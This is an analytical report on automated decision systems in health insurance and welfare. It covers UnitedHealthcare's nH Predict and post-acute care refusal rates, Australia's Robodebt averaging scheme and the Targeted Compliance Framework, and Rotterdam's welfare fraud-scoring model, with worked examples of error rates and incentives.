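Medicare Advantage insurers often require prior authorisation, so a patient or provider must get the insurer's approval before care begins. The subcommittee obtained figures for post-acute care, meaning admission to a skilled nursing facility, an inpatient rehabilitation facility or a long-term acute care hospital. The table shows how often UnitedHealthcare initially refused authorisation.

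| Requests to UnitedHealthcare | Refused in 2019 | Refused in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All types of care | 7.3% | 7.6% |
| All post-acute care | 8.7% | 22.7% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 1.4% | 12.6% |

Only overall rates like those in the first row were public, so regulators could not see the change in the other two rows. In 2022, CVS also refused requests for post-acute care at about three times its overall refusal rate, and Humana refused them at more than 16 times its overall rate.

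The first full year in which naviHealth managed post-acute care for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage members was 2022. There is little evidence that nH Predict caused the increase. These figures count refusals to admit patients, whereas the complaints about nH Predict mostly concern patients whose cover stopped after admission. A company presentation from January 2022 did describe a coordinator using nH Predict in the hospital to determine the "optimal" placement. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the presentation was wrong if it implied that the algorithm decided admissions.

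The refusal rate had also started rising earlier, reaching 10.9 per cent in 2020. In early 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested another model, which approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to human reviewers. According to the minutes of an internal meeting, reviews became faster and refusals more common, and the extra refusals were due to evidence against the request that the original review had missed. The model may have made reviewers more careful, or it may have steered them towards reasons to refuse.

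The subcommittee called the data troubling regardless of whether software or people had made the decisions. That is a fair reading, because the figures are good evidence that UnitedHealthcare became much stricter about expensive care but do little to show which tool was responsible.

### The Inspector General's reports and the senators' letters

In June 2026 the Inspector General of the US health department published two reports on requests that insurers processed in June 2024. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) summarised them in a letter to Humana's chief executive. Humana refused 72 per cent of requests for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which provide intensive therapy, while 16 smaller insurers refused an average of 41 per cent. The Inspector General found it unclear why some insurers refused so much more often than others. Humana also refused 13.5 per cent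 of requests for skilled nursing facilities, up from 6.3 per cent in 2022.

Humana and other large insurers have said that they are reducing the burden of prior authorisation, and in July 2025 Humana announced that it was speeding up this work. The senators wrote that the new reports cast doubt on such claims. The June 2024 figures do not support the senators on this point, because they date from four months before the subcommittee published its findings and more than a year before Humana's announcement. The figures do suggest that refusals remained common after stricter federal coverage rules took effect in January 2024.

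The letter also overstates one finding. It says that almost all initial refusals for skilled nursing facilities were later overturned, but the title of the Inspector General's report refers to nearly all *appealed* refusals. The senators asked Humana to reply by 28 July. They sent similar letters to UnitedHealthcare and CVS, according to *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, from Senator Richard Blumenthal's office. None of the three companies appears to have published a reply.

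### The "90 per cent error rate"

The most widely quoted figure about nH Predict involves the same confusion between all refusals and appealed refusals. In November 2023 the estates of two patients, Gene Lokken and Dale Tetzloff, sued UnitedHealth. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that the company knew the model had "a 90% error rate" and kept using it because only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders would appeal. Potter explains that the 90 per cent is the share of challenged refusals that were eventually reversed. It does not measure the share of all forecasts or all refusals that were wrong.

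Suppose an insurer issues 10,000 refusals, patients appeal 0.2 per cent of them, and 90 per cent of those appeals succeed. Patients then win 18 of 20 appeals, and it is unknown whether the other 9,980 refusals were correct. The insurer's error rate could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent, if all the unappealed refusals were correct, to 99.98 per cent, if all of them were wrong.

More generally, let a be the share of refusals that patients appeal, v the share of those appeals that succeed, and u the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. If every appeal reached the right answer, the true error rate is

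e = av + (1 − a)u

Appeals reveal a and v but don't directly measure u, which can be anything from 0 to 1. When a is tiny, u determines almost the whole result.

The 0.2 per cent also looks low for Medicare Advantage. Across the market, patients appealed just under 10 per cent of refused requests in 2022. Potter gives about 12 per cent for 2023, when more than 80 per cent of appeals succeeded. With a at 12 per cent and v at 80 per cent, the true error rate could be anywhere from 9.6 to 97.6 per cent. Insurers refused 3.2 million requests that year, so even at the lower limit about 307,000 refusals were wrong.

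Even that limit holds only if every reversed refusal was a mistake. Some appeals succeed because a doctor sends notes that were missing from the original request, so the first reviewer may have made a reasonable decision on the evidence available. An upheld refusal can also be wrong.

A much better method is to sample from all refusals, including those nobody appealed, and check each one against the coverage rules. The Inspector General did this for requests refused in 2019 and reported in 2022 that insurers should have approved 13 per cent of the refused prior authorisation requests. The sample covered many kinds of care, and naviHealth had not yet taken over UnitedHealthcare's post-acute cases, so this was not a test of nH Predict. The result is far below 90 per cent, but it still implied that insurers had wrongly refused about 85,000 requests in a year.

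### Who appeals, and what waiting costs

People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the success rate of appeals higher than the true error rate. But an appeal takes energy, paperwork and often a relative who can deal with the insurer. A patient who is confused after a stroke and has no family nearby may not appeal even with a strong case. Appeal figures alone are not enough to determine which effect is larger.

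Before ending cover for a stay, an insurer must send the patient a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage, normally at least two days in advance. The patient can then ask an outside reviewer for a fast decision. A patient who stays may have to pay the facility for the extra days if the reviewer rules against them or decides late, while one who goes home to avoid that risk loses the therapy. Patients with savings can afford to wait for a decision, so the right to appeal is more useful to them.

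Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint*, UnitedHealth states that appeals were submitted on his behalf and admits that the plan did not cover the services he received after the refusal. His appeals evidently failed, so a calculation that treats every upheld refusal as correct would count his case in the insurer's favour, although it is the leading example in a lawsuit alleging wrongful refusals.

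A patient who wins an appeal may soon receive another notice ending their cover. In their July letter, the senators asked Humana how many patients this had happened to and how soon the next notice came. A patient who has to appeal every week or two may eventually give up.

Appeals also put little financial pressure on insurers. Suppose that ending a stay saves the insurer D dollars, which it has to pay after all only if the patient appeals and wins. Ignoring the cost of handling appeals, the insurer keeps on average

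D(1 − av)

After appeals, an insurer still keeps 99.8 per cent of the savings from its denials on the complaint's figures, and about 90 per cent on the market-wide figures for 2023. To find its mistakes, it would need to review the cases of patients who did not appeal.

In December 2022, a group of UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to end in an appeal. The following month, an email about the group's next meeting noted a high level of appeals and reversals in post-acute care. The group's stated aim was to make the correct decision early, which would help patients if it applied to everyone. But if reviewers took extra care only with people likely to appeal, fewer appeals would succeed and the company's record would improve, while patients unlikely to appeal would be no better off.

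### Where the lawsuit stands

A ruling on 13 February 2025 allowed part of the case against UnitedHealth to proceed (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). Only two claims remain, both based on contract, according to the company's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026). They concern UnitedHealthcare's plan documents, which stated that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

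The court may therefore never decide how accurate nH Predict was. The patients' case could depend on showing that software, rather than doctors, in effect made the decisions, whether or not those decisions were medically sound. The *Class Action Complaint* (2024) in the parallel suit against Humana similarly challenges the process that Humana used, not the refusal of any individual claim.

UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the exchange of evidence at first to whether it had used nH Predict instead of physicians for the named patients. The court refused in September 2025. In March 2026 it ordered the company to produce at least some of the documents in six of the seven categories the patients had requested, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The documents include staff performance reviews and pay data, according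 to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. These records could show whether the 1 per cent target existed as reported and what happened to employees who missed it.

The patients also argue in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review process they had been promised. The memorandum opposed UnitedHealth's late request to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly prevents courts from second-guessing prices filed with a regulator. On 1 September 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed the company to add it.

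The court has not yet decided whether the patients can sue on behalf of all affected members. *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gave them until 31 December 2026 to request this and set 6 December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. The court may extend these dates, because in September it told both sides to propose extensions. Two of the plaintiffs, Carol Clemens and William Hull, have already been replaced by representatives of their estates.

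### What the coverage rules require

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs Medicare, tightened the rules for Medicare Advantage in 2023, and some changes took effect on 1 January 2024. Insurers must decide whether care is medically necessary based on the patient's circumstances, including their medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. They may refuse post-acute care in a particular setting only if they find that the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for care there. They may apply their own criteria only where traditional Medicare's are not fully established.

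In February 2024 CMS sent insurers a memo explaining how the rules apply to algorithms. An insurer may use software to help predict how long a patient will stay, but it may not end cover based on the prediction alone. It must first reassess the patient's condition. In the ten-patient example, the insurer could use the 16.6-day figure to plan ahead, but before ending cover on day 17 it would have to reassess the patient who needs 30 days, and it would find that she still needs care.

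This is the right rule for the problem, but it is hard to enforce. A reviewer can start from the projected date, search the notes for signs of progress, and write a refusal that refers only to the patient. An auditor reading that file alone might find nothing wrong. The pattern would show up only across many files, if refusals clustered around the projected dates more closely than the patients' recoveries could explain.

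The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations recommended that CMS collect refusal figures for each type of care, audit insurers whose refusal rates rise sharply, and expand its rules to keep software from unduly influencing human reviewers. In July 2026 the senators wrote that the gaps in reporting remained.

### Paying reviewers from averted spending

Traditional Medicare has required far less prior authorisation than Medicare Advantage. Potter reports fewer than 400,000 reviews in traditional Medicare in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. CMS is now testing more prior authorisation in traditional Medicare through the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for a limited set of services that CMS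 considers vulnerable to waste or fraud. These services include skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees, but not stays in nursing facilities.

Under the design that CMS announced in 2025, a company receives a share of the spending its reviews avert, adjusted for the quality of its work. In simplified form,

payment = s × q × A

where A is the averted spending, s the company's share and q the adjustment for quality. If s were 10 per cent and q were 1, refusing a $20,000 implant would earn the company $2,000, and approving it would earn nothing. A wrong refusal that nobody contests could add as much to A as a correct one, so the formula gives the reviewer a smaller version of the Medicare Advantage insurer's incentive.

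CMS included several safeguards. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request, and doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like. They can also skip the advance request, and then the company reviews the claim after treatment and before Medicare pays. The model excludes emergency care and services that would put patients at substantial risk if delayed. CMS also planned to audit the companies' decisions.

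Medicare Advantage insurers already cite the clinician's signature as a safeguard, but it does not show how much the software influenced the decision. Resubmission helps patients whose doctors have time to pursue it. The quality adjustment and the audits could do more, provided that CMS regularly checks a random sample of refusals, including those that nobody contested. The reviewers also have an easier task than those who decide when rehabilitation should end, because records can usually show whether a patient tried physiotherapy before asking for knee surgery, but not how many more days she needs before she can climb her own stairs.

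## Averaged annual income used as proof of welfare debt in Australia

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for reclaiming welfare overpayments, ran from 2015 to 2019. It divided a person's yearly income by the number of fortnights in the year and treated the result as what the person had earned in each fortnight. Unlike nH Predict, it did not forecast anything. ifa's *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme ‘cruel and crude’* puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, claimed from more than 400,000 people.

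Robodebt's stated purpose was to recover money from people who had received more than they were entitled to. Recipients needed to be paid the correct amount. Working-age benefits in Australia depend on income in each fortnight, so recipients reported their earnings every two weeks to Centrelink, the service that pays the benefits. The Department of Human Services ran Centrelink and designed Robodebt. A separate department, the Department of Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and law.

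### How averaging creates a debt

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, loses her job, and spends the other 13 on a benefit of A$600 a fortnight. She earns nothing while on the benefit and truthfully reports this every time. Her tax record shows A$26,000 for the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified rule that cuts the benefit by 50 cents for each dollar of income above A$100, the reduction in each fortnight on benefit is

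0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = 450

Over 13 fortnights this gives a debt of 450 × 13, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing.

The table compares her with two hypothetical people who lie about their earnings. All three earn A$26,000 in the year, receive the benefit for 13 fortnights, and report no earnings for those fortnights.

| Person | Earnings per fortnight off benefit | Earnings per fortnight on benefit | True debt | Debt from averaging |
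|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works, then loses her job | A$2,000 | A$0 | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Works all year and hides it | A$1,000 | A$1,000 | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| Works only while on benefit and hides it | A$0 | A$2,000 | A$7,800 | A$5,850 |

The third person owes the whole benefit for 13 fortnights, because A$2,000 of earnings would have reduced it to zero. Averaging gives the correct result only for the second person. The annual totals are identical, so no one can tell from them who was honest.

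Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the later public inquiry, explained in The Conversation that the method assumes stable earnings all year, which is unlikely for people who don't work standard full-time hours. Averaging was especially likely to misstate students' earnings, because the Australian tax year starts in July and the academic year starts early in the calendar year. A student who worked full time until January and then began a course would have wages and the first months of student benefit in the same tax year.

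Averaging can be reasonable when there is other evidence that someone's income was regular. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), staff had used it before 2015, but not often, and usually with the recipient's agreement. In 2014 the Department of Human Services compared averaged debts with the amounts its staff had calculated manually, and just over 95 per cent differed. Some of the differences may have been small, but the department had good evidence before the launch that averaging rarely gave the right figure.

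### The savings target

The government judged the scheme mainly by how much it would save the federal budget, and a false debt counted toward those savings as much as a real one if the person paid it. In 2014, staff in the department's compliance branch were under pressure to review more cases, and they proposed averaging as a way to do it. Scott Morrison, who became social services minister that December, made clear to officials and the public that he wanted savings from welfare.

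A royal commission, the most powerful kind of public inquiry in Australia, later examined the scheme. It found that the government could not have achieved the promised savings without averaging, and that welfare fraud was minuscule, despite what ministers had implied over the years.

The department tested the process on 2,600 recipients in May and June 2015. About 60 per cent did not respond to its attempts to contact them, far more than the budget estimates had assumed. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the department's secretary, its most senior official, but a manager stopped it from going to her, and the scheme began on 1 July.

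The savings never reached the promised level. The department had overestimated the number of debts and their average size. When the online system failed, it also had to bring in large numbers of temporary workers to handle enquiries.

### Moving the burden of proof

Before Robodebt, staff who found a mismatch between tax records and the income a welfare recipient had reported could investigate it and ask the employer for payslips. Under Robodebt, the department asked the recipient to explain the difference. From July 2016, recipients had to do this mainly through a website. If they accepted the annual figure or did not reply, the department could calculate the debt from their averaged annual income.

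The department asked about income as far back as the 2010–11 tax year. People who had thrown away their payslips, or whose employer had closed, had little evidence to dispute an average. Others had moved and never saw the department's letter. The department sent debts to private collectors and took money from some people's tax refunds. In late 2016 Parliament removed the six-year limit on recovering welfare debts and allowed the department, in some circumstances, to stop debtors from leaving the country.

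About 80 per cent of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 led to a debt. Critics called the remaining 20 per cent the error rate, which the department denied. The true error rate was probably much higher, because the 80 per cent included false debts created by averaging.

The Attorney-General's Department summarises the commission's view that the scheme traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money". The commission knew of people who had died by suicide after the human services department claimed debts from them. By July 2017 the human services minister, Alan Tudge, knew of at least two deaths in which the family considered the scheme a factor. The commission criticised him for not ordering a comprehensive review.

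### The government's defence

Ministers said they were recovering taxpayers' money from people who were not entitled to it. Officials said that averaging was a long-standing practice, that they used it only as a last resort, and that recipients had a chance to correct the figures first. They also said the department had not changed how it assessed income or calculated debts.

This defence is partly sound, because some people are overpaid and a large gap between a tax record and a person's own reports is a good reason to ask questions. But the department treated a failure to answer as proof of debt. It also knew from its pilot that most people might not answer, so the "last resort" was always likely to become routine.

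### Warnings inside the government

In 2014 a lawyer at the Department of Social Services advised that a debt based on averaging might not be consistent with the law. In January 2015 another official there strongly advised a deputy secretary against the plan. The Department of Human Services responded by removing words such as "averaging" and "smoothing" from its draft brief to the minister.

Morrison signed the brief on 20 February 2015. According to LSJ, the brief still mentioned that averaging might require a change in the law. The proposal that went to cabinet's spending committee the following month did not mention averaging and said the department would assess income the same way as before. The commission found that Morrison allowed cabinet to be misled because he did not ask about the contradiction. Morrison has rejected the findings against him.

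Front-line staff also objected. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, became concerned that the process could not find the information needed to calculate a debt properly. She raised this with her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, then with her director, and in January 2017 she wrote to the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell. The commission found that Campbell failed to engage with her concerns.

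That same month an official standing in for Campbell asked for legal advice on averaging, which the department had never obtained. The commission found that Campbell told staff to stop work on the request because she was worried that the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, might discover that the scheme was unlawful. In 2018 an outside law firm gave the Department of Social Services draft advice that averaging was unlawful, and the department never asked for a final version.

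Taylor and the lawyers could escalate their concerns but could not stop the scheme. Each warning went no further than senior officials who had promised the savings or knew the minister wanted them.

### Why winning an appeal changed so little

Recipients could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which heard welfare cases in two tiers. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes many first-tier decisions against averaging. One tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, ruled in 2017 that averaged income alone could not prove a debt.

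The department did not appeal these rulings. An appeal would have gone to the second tier, which published its decisions, so thousands of other people could have learned from a second loss that their debts were invalid. First-tier decisions were private and did not bind the department in other cases, so it could correct one person's debt and keep sending letters to everyone else.

Losing individual cases also cost the department little, as it did Medicare Advantage insurers. The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each. At that average, 1,000 successful appeals would have cost the department less than 1 per cent of that total.

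The Ombudsman was better placed to examine the whole scheme. In his April 2017 report, he recommended fairer treatment and clearer letters but did not decide whether averaging was lawful, and the government used the report to defend the scheme. The commission later concluded that the two departments had acted to deceive his office, and that this had blocked one of the best opportunities to end the scheme.

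### The test cases, refunds and settlements

Two women supported by Victoria Legal Aid then took the government to the Federal Court. Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, sued in February 2019. The department recalculated her debt as zero, and the government argued that the court had nothing left to decide. Deanna Amato sued later that year over a debt of about A$2,700, for which the department had taken her tax refund. The department then obtained her pay records, found that she owed A$1.48, and returned the money. She still had a claim for interest, which helped her case continue.

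In November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. Later that month it agreed to court orders declaring Amato's debt invalid. Because the government conceded the case, no judge had to examine the full scheme at a trial, although news reports often describe the outcome as a ruling against the whole scheme. The concession still made thousands of other debts indefensible.

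In 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and began paying refunds. Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised that June, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The government had taken money from 381,000 people, but the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

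The government also settled a class action in 2020. The New Daily puts the settlement's value at A$1.2 billion, but most of that was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation. Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in 2021 and called the scheme "a massive failure of public administration".

The people in the class action settled before the royal commission revealed how much officials had known. They later challenged the settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation, subject to the court's approval. The additional sum was more than four times the original amount, which suggests that they would have received much more in the first settlement if they had had this evidence.

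### What the Royal Commission recommended

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations, two of which directly concern automated decisions. It recommended that the government:

- consider a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, with a clear path to review, plain-language explanations on departments' websites, and business rules and algorithms open to independent experts
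- consider giving a new or existing body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their fairness and how easy the systems are to use.

Because both recommendations use the word "consider", the government could accept them without committing to a new law or regulator. In November 2023 it accepted nearly all of the commission's recommendations, at least in principle. The Attorney-General's Department began consulting on a legal framework a year later. As of December 2026, Parliament does not appear to have passed that framework, and no body appears to have received the general power to audit automated decisions.

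Related reforms have progressed further. An amendment to the Privacy Act requires organisations, including federal agencies, to describe certain automated decisions in their privacy policies from 10 December 2026. This gives people some notice but does not let outside experts examine the algorithms. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal in October 2024, must publish decisions that involve significant points of law. If that rule had existed in 2017, the early rulings against averaging would have been much harder to ignore.

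The commission also recommended reinstating the six-year limit on debt recovery, consulting front-line staff about new programmes, and setting up a system to alert senior officials to important tribunal rulings. In 2026, the government's aged-care assessment was found not to comply with two of the commission's recommendations, which suggests that departments have not applied its lessons consistently.

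### The Targeted Compliance Framework

While the government was responding to Robodebt, another partly automated welfare system was unlawfully cancelling payments. Since 2018, the Targeted Compliance Framework has penalised job seekers for missing required tasks, such as appointments and job applications. Its stated target is people who persistently fail to meet their obligations without a valid reason, and it identifies them largely by counting recorded failures. Private employment services companies record many of these failures.

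A job seeker who collects enough demerits enters a "penalty zone". In that zone, the first failure without a reasonable excuse costs a week's payment, the second costs two weeks', and the third gets the payment cancelled. The person must then wait four weeks and apply again.

Until April 2022, the law required the government to impose a penalty once it was satisfied that the person had persistently failed to comply and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may" in the law, so an official also had to consider whether cancelling the payment was appropriate. For example, an official might decide against it if someone missed a morning appointment but turned up that afternoon. The software did not change, and it still cancelled the payment automatically when an official recorded that there was no reasonable excuse.

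The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains how the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) missed the problem. Its policy staff thought its lawyers understood the automation, and the lawyers thought the policy staff understood the effect of the new wording. DEWR also believed the amendment only reflected existing practice, so it saw no need to change anything.

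Between April 2022 and July 2024 the system unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people in this way. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) reports that 46 per cent of them were First Nations people, who made up an average of 16 per cent of people using the main employment service over most of that period. About a quarter had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness or homelessness.

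### Who paused the penalties

DEWR's secretary paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024. That September, the secretary paused a second type of cancellation, which applied to people whose payments were already suspended and who did not reconnect with employment services within four weeks. Further pauses followed in March 2025. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found a significant delay between the department's discovery of the error and the first pause, and the secretary did not formally notify the Ombudsman until December 2024.

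The pause was partial because automated systems and employment services companies could still suspend people's payments throughout it, as the Antipoverty Centre (2026) points out in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*.

The consulting firm Deloitte reviewed DEWR's software and reported in June 2025 that it could not provide assurance about the integrity or appropriateness of the system's decisions. It found that the system was increasingly unstable and that its logic did not match the law. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to the independent assurance review* (2025) says that the review did not cover human decisions or the systems at Services Australia, the successor to the Department of Human Services.

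By 1 December 2025 the government had repaid 604 people a total of A$872,963.80. The average repayment was about A$1,445, close to four weeks of the basic payment. The Ombudsman found it unfair that people who wanted compensation for other losses had to find old records to support their claims, although the agencies had made the error. Robodebt had placed a similar burden on people trying to disprove a debt.

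### Who restarted them, and on what assurance

On 26 October 2026 DEWR resumed cancellations for people who do not reconnect within four weeks and suspensions for people who refuse suitable work. Its secretary, Simon Duggan, made the decision. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan (2026) had said in August that paused powers would resume only once he was satisfied they would operate lawfully. He required system testing, better guidance for decision-makers and additional safeguards before the restart. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the department cited "necessary IT changes" and "improved guidance and training" when it confirmed the restart.

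These conditions are sensible, but the secretary of the department that runs the system had to judge whether they were met. The Ombudsman's recommendation against restarting too early also left that judgment to the secretary, and it covered only the type of cancellation that had affected the 964 people. Cancellations of that type are still paused, and DEWR expects to resume them in early 2027 with more human involvement in decisions.

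The type of cancellation that has resumed affects far more people. In a joint statement, the Antipoverty Centre and four other groups that advise the department on the framework say that these rules led to more than 80,000 cancellations in one year before the pause. One of the groups, Economic Justice Australia, estimates that about 310,000 people have had payments cancelled illegally. The Ombudsman's two reports did not investigate these cancellations in detail, though he knew of concerns about them. The groups say that the department has not answered their legal questions. The Point's *Centrelink penalties resume amid warnings of unlawful payment cancellations and inadequate safeguards* (2026) reports that the Antipoverty Centre published a guide to recipients' rights in response to the restart.

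The same 2022 Act that changed "must" to "may" required the secretary to establish a Digital Protections Framework covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility, but the framework is still not in place. DEWR had a draft when the Robodebt commission reported in 2023, but the secretary postponed the framework so that it would be consistent with the government's wider reform of automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that the department could have adopted the protections and revised them later. DEWR's *Assuring the integrity of the Targeted Compliance Framework* says that the department consulted the public on a new draft in September 2026 and was still considering the responses after cancellations had resumed.

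## Past investigations used to predict welfare fraud in Europe

Several European welfare agencies use a model to choose which claimants to investigate. A fraud score only determines whose files an investigator will open, so it has less power than Robodebt's calculations, which were treated as proof of a debt. But an investigator may demand bank statements, summon people to interviews and, in the Netherlands, visit their homes unannounced.

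The method is similar everywhere. The agency trains a model on past investigations to predict what an investigator would conclude about each claimant. It then scores everyone who claims or applies, and refers those with the highest scores to its investigators. Agencies usually say they do this to stop fraud and to catch mistakes before they grow into large debts.

### What an investigator's finding leaves out

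The target variable is normally some version of "an investigator found something wrong", which is broader than fraud. A claimant may fail to report a new flatmate because she is hiding the rent or because she didn't know it mattered. *Fraud and error in the benefit system*, published by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, separates the two. It counts an overpayment as fraud only if, among other things, the claimant could reasonably be expected to understand how the wrong information affected their entitlement. If a model's label merges fraud with honest mistakes, a high score may mean only that someone is likely to get a form wrong.

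The records also cover only people whom the agency chose to investigate. If staff investigated more people in one neighbourhood, they found more fraud there, and a model trained on their findings will send them back to it.

### Counting only the agency's losses

An agency can pay people too much or too little. Suppose it overpays Ann by £30 a week, underpays Ben by £50 and pays Carol correctly. If the agency counts only overpayments, its weekly error is

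Σ max(paid − due, 0) = £30

The total amount by which its payments are wrong is

Σ |paid − due| = £80

A fraud team judged on the first figure has no reason to look for Ben. A model trained to find overpayments will not flag him either, because his record has the same "no overpayment" label as Carol's.

In the UK, people like Ben lose a lot of money to underpayment. The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs* reports that claimants received £4 billion less than they were entitled to, while the Department for Work and Pensions overpaid £9.5 billion. Beyond the Vote (2026), summarising a report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, says that government mistakes caused £1.2 billion of underpayments in 2024–25, more than the £1.0 billion of overpayments they caused.

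DWP's *Background information and methodology note* explains that the department measures what it calls unfulfilled eligibility by reviewing randomly selected cases. But DWP publishes the result as a separate statistic. Its main financial commitment is to save £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt by 2030–31, and finding Ben would not add to that total.

### When most claims are correct

Serious errors are uncommon, so even a good model mostly flags people whose claims have none. Suppose 500 of an agency's 10,000 claimants have a serious error in their claim. If its model flags 1,000 people and 250 of them have such an error, the other 750 were flagged wrongly.

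| | Serious error | No serious error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 250 | 8,750 | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The agency investigates 750 people needlessly and misses 250 errors. It could still call the model 90 per cent accurate, since the model classified 9,000 of the 10,000 people correctly, but a rule that flagged nobody would be 95 per cent accurate.

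If b is the share of claimants with a serious error, r the share of those errors that the model finds and f the share of claimants it flags, the share of flags that are right is

br/f = (0.05 × 0.5)/0.1 = 0.25

The result depends heavily on b, the share of claimants with a serious error. If b were only 1 per cent, and the model were just as good at telling apart claimants with and without serious errors, only about 6 per cent of its flags would be right.

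On these figures, 1,000 claimants chosen at random would include about 50 with a serious error. The agency would find a fifth as many as with the model and needlessly investigate the other 950. An agency that is going to investigate 1,000 people anyway therefore has a real argument for using the model.

Random checks spread the burden of investigation across claimants. If an agency randomly checked 10 per cent of claimants each year, about one in 100,000 would be picked five years running. A model can flag the same honest person every year because the characteristics that raised her score haven't changed. Random checks also show how common errors are, which an agency cannot learn by checking only people who looked suspicious.

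### Rotterdam's 315 inputs

The Dutch city of Rotterdam began scoring its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients in 2017, using a model it had built with the consultancy Accenture. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent two years obtaining the model and its code. The city refused to release the training data but accidentally included it in the source code of some charts. Lighthouse Reports' *A detailed explainer on what we did and how we did it* describes how the journalists then analysed the version used in 2020 and 2021.

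The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, neighbourhood, relationships, about 20 measures of language, and caseworkers' subjective notes, some about people's appearance. It ran each person through 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions, such as whether the person was a woman, that ended in a number. Each new tree corrected some of the errors of the earlier ones. The model combined the numbers into a score between 0 and 1. Each year, the city selected the people with the highest scores, 1,000 on average.

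The label covered both deliberate and accidental breaches of the rules. The past cases came from random checks, anonymous tips and "theme" investigations of particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. Mixing these sources can create false patterns. If tips uncover more breaches than theme investigations do, and more of the tips concern women, a model will associate being a woman with breaking the rules. Age was by far the most important input, and younger people scored higher, but only 52 of the roughly 12,700 people in the training data were under 27.

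To isolate the effect of one characteristic, the journalists made two copies of the training data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and scored both. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the high-risk threshold. Using the same method, the journalists found that people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to score above it as people with good Dutch. When they combined several characteristics, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

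These results show that the model scored some groups higher, but not that it was wrong about them more often. The city withheld the outcomes of the investigations, so Lighthouse Reports could not check whether the groups with higher scores had also broken the rules more often.

The model's poor performance is a stronger argument against it. The city found some breach in about 21 per cent of a random sample of cases, and its own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent better than random selection. If that refers to the share of selected people found in breach, 1,000 random checks would have found about 210 breaches and 1,000 checks chosen by the model about 315. The model would have led to about 105 more breaches being found, some of them honest mistakes, while the city would still have investigated about 685 people without finding a breach.

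Rotterdam stopped using the model in 2021, two years before the journalists published. The city's audit office had issued a report on the city's algorithms. *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI*, an article on the Dutch local government news site Gemeente.nu, calls that report extremely critical. Rotterdam says its own tests also found bias, and that changing the inputs four times did not remove it. The city confirmed that it never used the code it had written to check whether certain groups were over-represented among the high scores.

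The city defended the system's aim. Recipients have to report changes in their lives, and the longer a mistake goes unnoticed, the more they may have to repay. That is a good reason to check claims, but it applies equally to random checks.

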